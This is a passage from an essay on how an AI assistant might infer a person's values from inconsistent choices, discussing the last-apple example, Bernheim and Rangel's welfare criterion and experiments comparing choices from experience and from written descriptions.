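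de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives an example of a more robust preference. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. We could invent an exception, such as a cousin who breeds scorpions, but changing the order of the options or the wording of the question would hardly make anyone welcome one.

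Vlaev accepts that people can be quite stable when they know their own past behaviour well or when similar situations recur. He also mentions a rival view that the brain has absolute values but estimates them imprecisely, so it uses comparisons to improve the estimates. Choices that change with context are compatible with both views.

Vlaev's doubts about untasted foods don't depend on the experiments, but de Font-Reaulx's definition of a value offers a reply. On this definition, what someone values depends on how she would judge an outcome if she met it, so she can have values about things she has never considered. Vlaev could answer that her judgement would depend on how she met it. That is plausible for two unfamiliar novels but not for the scorpion. In any case, an assistant needs a complete ranking only of the outcomes it can affect.

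### The last apple

Some choices seem to conflict only because we don't know the person's reasons. In an example from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, which Vlaev also discusses, a diner takes an apple when the fruit basket comes round, unless it is the last one. She likes apples, but she also cares about manners. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of many, so neither choice is a mistake.

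Vlaev thinks such exceptions are endless, so a program that listed the diner's preferences one context at a time would never finish. She might take the last apple after all if she remembered that her companions dislike apples, or if she wanted to retaliate for earlier rudeness.

It could do better by learning why she chooses as she does. De Font-Reaulx argues that many values are means to more basic ones, which allows a program to infer some values from others. Someone who gets a flu vaccination probably doesn't value the injection for itself. She wants to avoid flu, so she would probably value other ways of avoiding it too. He criticises simple utility functions for recording how much a person values something while leaving out the reason. In simplified form, his proposal is

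value of an outcome = its value in itself + the difference it makes to other things the person values.

Suppose the diner values eating an apple at 5 and someone else going without one at −10. When there are plenty of apples, taking one deprives nobody, so it is worth 5 to her. If taking the last apple creates an 80% chance that somebody goes without, it is worth 5 − 8, or −3, and she leaves it. If her companions dislike apples and the chance is only 10%, it is worth 5 − 1, or 4, and she takes it. Her two basic values stay the same in all three contexts. (The numbers are illustrative.)

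The problem is that we could explain away any inconsistency this way. Joe, too, becomes consistent if we describe his options as "the cake at the front" and "the cake at the back". As the impossibility result showed, we can't tell from behaviour alone which descriptions reflect something the person cares about.

A program could ask people why they chose as they did. The diner would probably say that she left the apple because it was the last one, whereas Joe might be embarrassed to learn that he had chosen cake for its position. But people can make up reasons, as Wu's raters did when they defended answers they had rejected. A stated reason is more credible if it predicts further choices. If the diner really was being considerate, she should be more willing to take the last apple when nobody else wants it.

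The same test helps with the participant. She might explain that she picked the 10-cent symbol because she likes to win often. That would be a good reason, but she picked the other gamble when the options were written out, even though the 10-cent one still offered a 75% chance of winning. So a liking for frequent wins can't by itself explain why she reversed. She would have to care about something that only the symbols have, such as their familiarity or the fact that one used to be the better of its pair. A program could ask whether she wants to give up money for that.

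Asking people to resolve an inconsistency may also change the preferences it is meant to reveal. Savage's own choices between Allais's gambles were inconsistent, so he rewrote the gambles as draws from 100 lottery tickets. In each choice, 89 tickets pay the same whichever gamble he takes, and the other 11 offer him the same alternatives both times. He decided that his second preference was an error and reversed it. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but point out that another line of thought might have led him to reverse the first preference instead. Savage accepted the preferences he reached by reflection, but that doesn't prove he had held them all along.

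### Ranking only what nobody disputes

The economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed a more cautious approach in 2009, which Infante and colleagues summarise. They separate a person's options from the *ancillary conditions*, features of the situation that may affect her choice but have no bearing on what is good for her. If she prefers one option to another under all such conditions, we may say it is better for her. If her preference changes with the conditions, we leave the two unranked.

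This criterion is attractive because nobody has to guess at hidden preferences or decide which of two conflicting choices is the real one. It would leave the participant's 10-cent and €1 gambles unranked, so an assistant would leave that choice to her. The assistant could still act for her when both kinds of choice agree. If she usually prefers a 75% chance of €1 to a 25% chance of 10 cents, both from experience and from written descriptions, it can safely replace the second gamble with the first.

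The rule has to be looser for real data. Even when the amounts were written down, people chose a plainly worse gamble about one time in ten, so hardly any ranking would remain if a single contrary choice were enough to reject it. A program could instead require that a person usually picks the same option in every context, but it would then need enough of her choices from each context to distinguish a reversal from a mistake.

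The criterion has a more serious weakness. It leaves many options unranked, yet it counts a mistake as a preference if the person makes it in every context. Suppose a customer chooses the more expensive energy tariff whenever she compares two, because she always misreads the standing charge. Her choices never conflict, so the criterion ranks the more expensive tariff above the cheaper one. Somebody must also decide what counts as an ancillary condition. If the number of apples left in the basket counts as one, the criterion can't rank taking an apple above leaving it, although the diner knows what she wants in each case.

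Bernheim and Rangel suggest ranking more pairs by first setting aside "suspect" choices, which are those made under conditions that impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out her decision. If choosing from memory counts as an impairment, only the participant's written choice remains, and the €1 gamble ranks higher. This brings back some purification, but it requires evidence about how she made the choice, beyond the fact that her choices conflict.

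### When the first choice is a mistake

The participant's choice of the 10-cent symbol need not be a mistake, since she may value €1 less than three times as much as 10 cents. Anlló and colleagues estimated how much people valued 10 points when they read about the gambles. The median participant treated them as worth about 2.8 points in Chile and 6.2 in Israel. Someone like the median Chilean participant might choose the small prize both times, and a program that corrected her choices would be replacing her attitude to risk with a different one.

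A choice between a 75% chance of 10 points and a 75% chance of 1 point gives better evidence. Only the prize differs, so no attitude to risk could justify preferring the second. Yet people who chose from experience took the 1-point option 44% of the time, compared with about 10% when they could read the amounts. Since choices from experience are often wrong when we know the right answer, we have a reason to distrust them when we don't. Range adaptation would produce this error, because each option had been the better one in its original pair.

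The written choice may be distorted too. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* explains that people give rare outcomes too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn from experience. It also reports that the two kinds of choice differ even when the outcomes are equally likely. Perhaps reading "25%" makes the €1 prize seem likelier than it is. Anlló and colleagues reply that the usual distortions are far too small to explain the reversal. Their participants had also seen the outcomes of both symbols after every choice, so they hadn't missed the large prize by not choosing its symbol. Distorted probabilities also couldn't explain the errors in the comparison where both chances were 75%.

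The participant also had better information when she made the written choice, because she could see what each option paid instead of having to remember it, as she did with the symbols. The people who valued the mug differently all had the same mug in front of them, so neither group was better informed. This is why it makes sense to trust the written choice about the gambles, while nobody can say which price for the mug is right.

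Three further checks would strengthen the case for discarding her first choice. First, the experimenter could ask what she thinks each symbol pays. If she believes the 10-cent symbol pays more, her choice rests on a false belief. Second, she could learn the true amounts and choose between the symbols again. If she switches to the €1 symbol, she was probably after money in her first choice too, but if she stays with the 10-cent symbol, she may like it for its own sake. Third, the experimenter could describe the gambles in several ways, such as percentages and likely winnings from 100 plays (about €25 against €7.50), to test whether her written preference depends on the wording. However, a preference about 100 plays need not apply to a single play.

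De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI system should do when someone wants a thing only because of a false belief, such as a smoker who thinks smoking barely affects his health and would otherwise stop. The participant's case is easier, because an assistant can simply tell her what the symbols pay and let her decide. If it can't reach her, it has good reason to pick the €1 gamble, unless other evidence suggests that she strongly dislikes risk.

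The same confidence would be harder to justify about a medical treatment, because no one can look up what each outcome is worth to the patient. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences represent human values poorly, and that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected have negotiated. A medical assistant might then have a duty to explain the risks in more than one way and check whether the patient's answer changes. It would not have to decide in advance which of her choices shows what she values. But people would have to agree on the standards, and their judgements about those may also depend on context.
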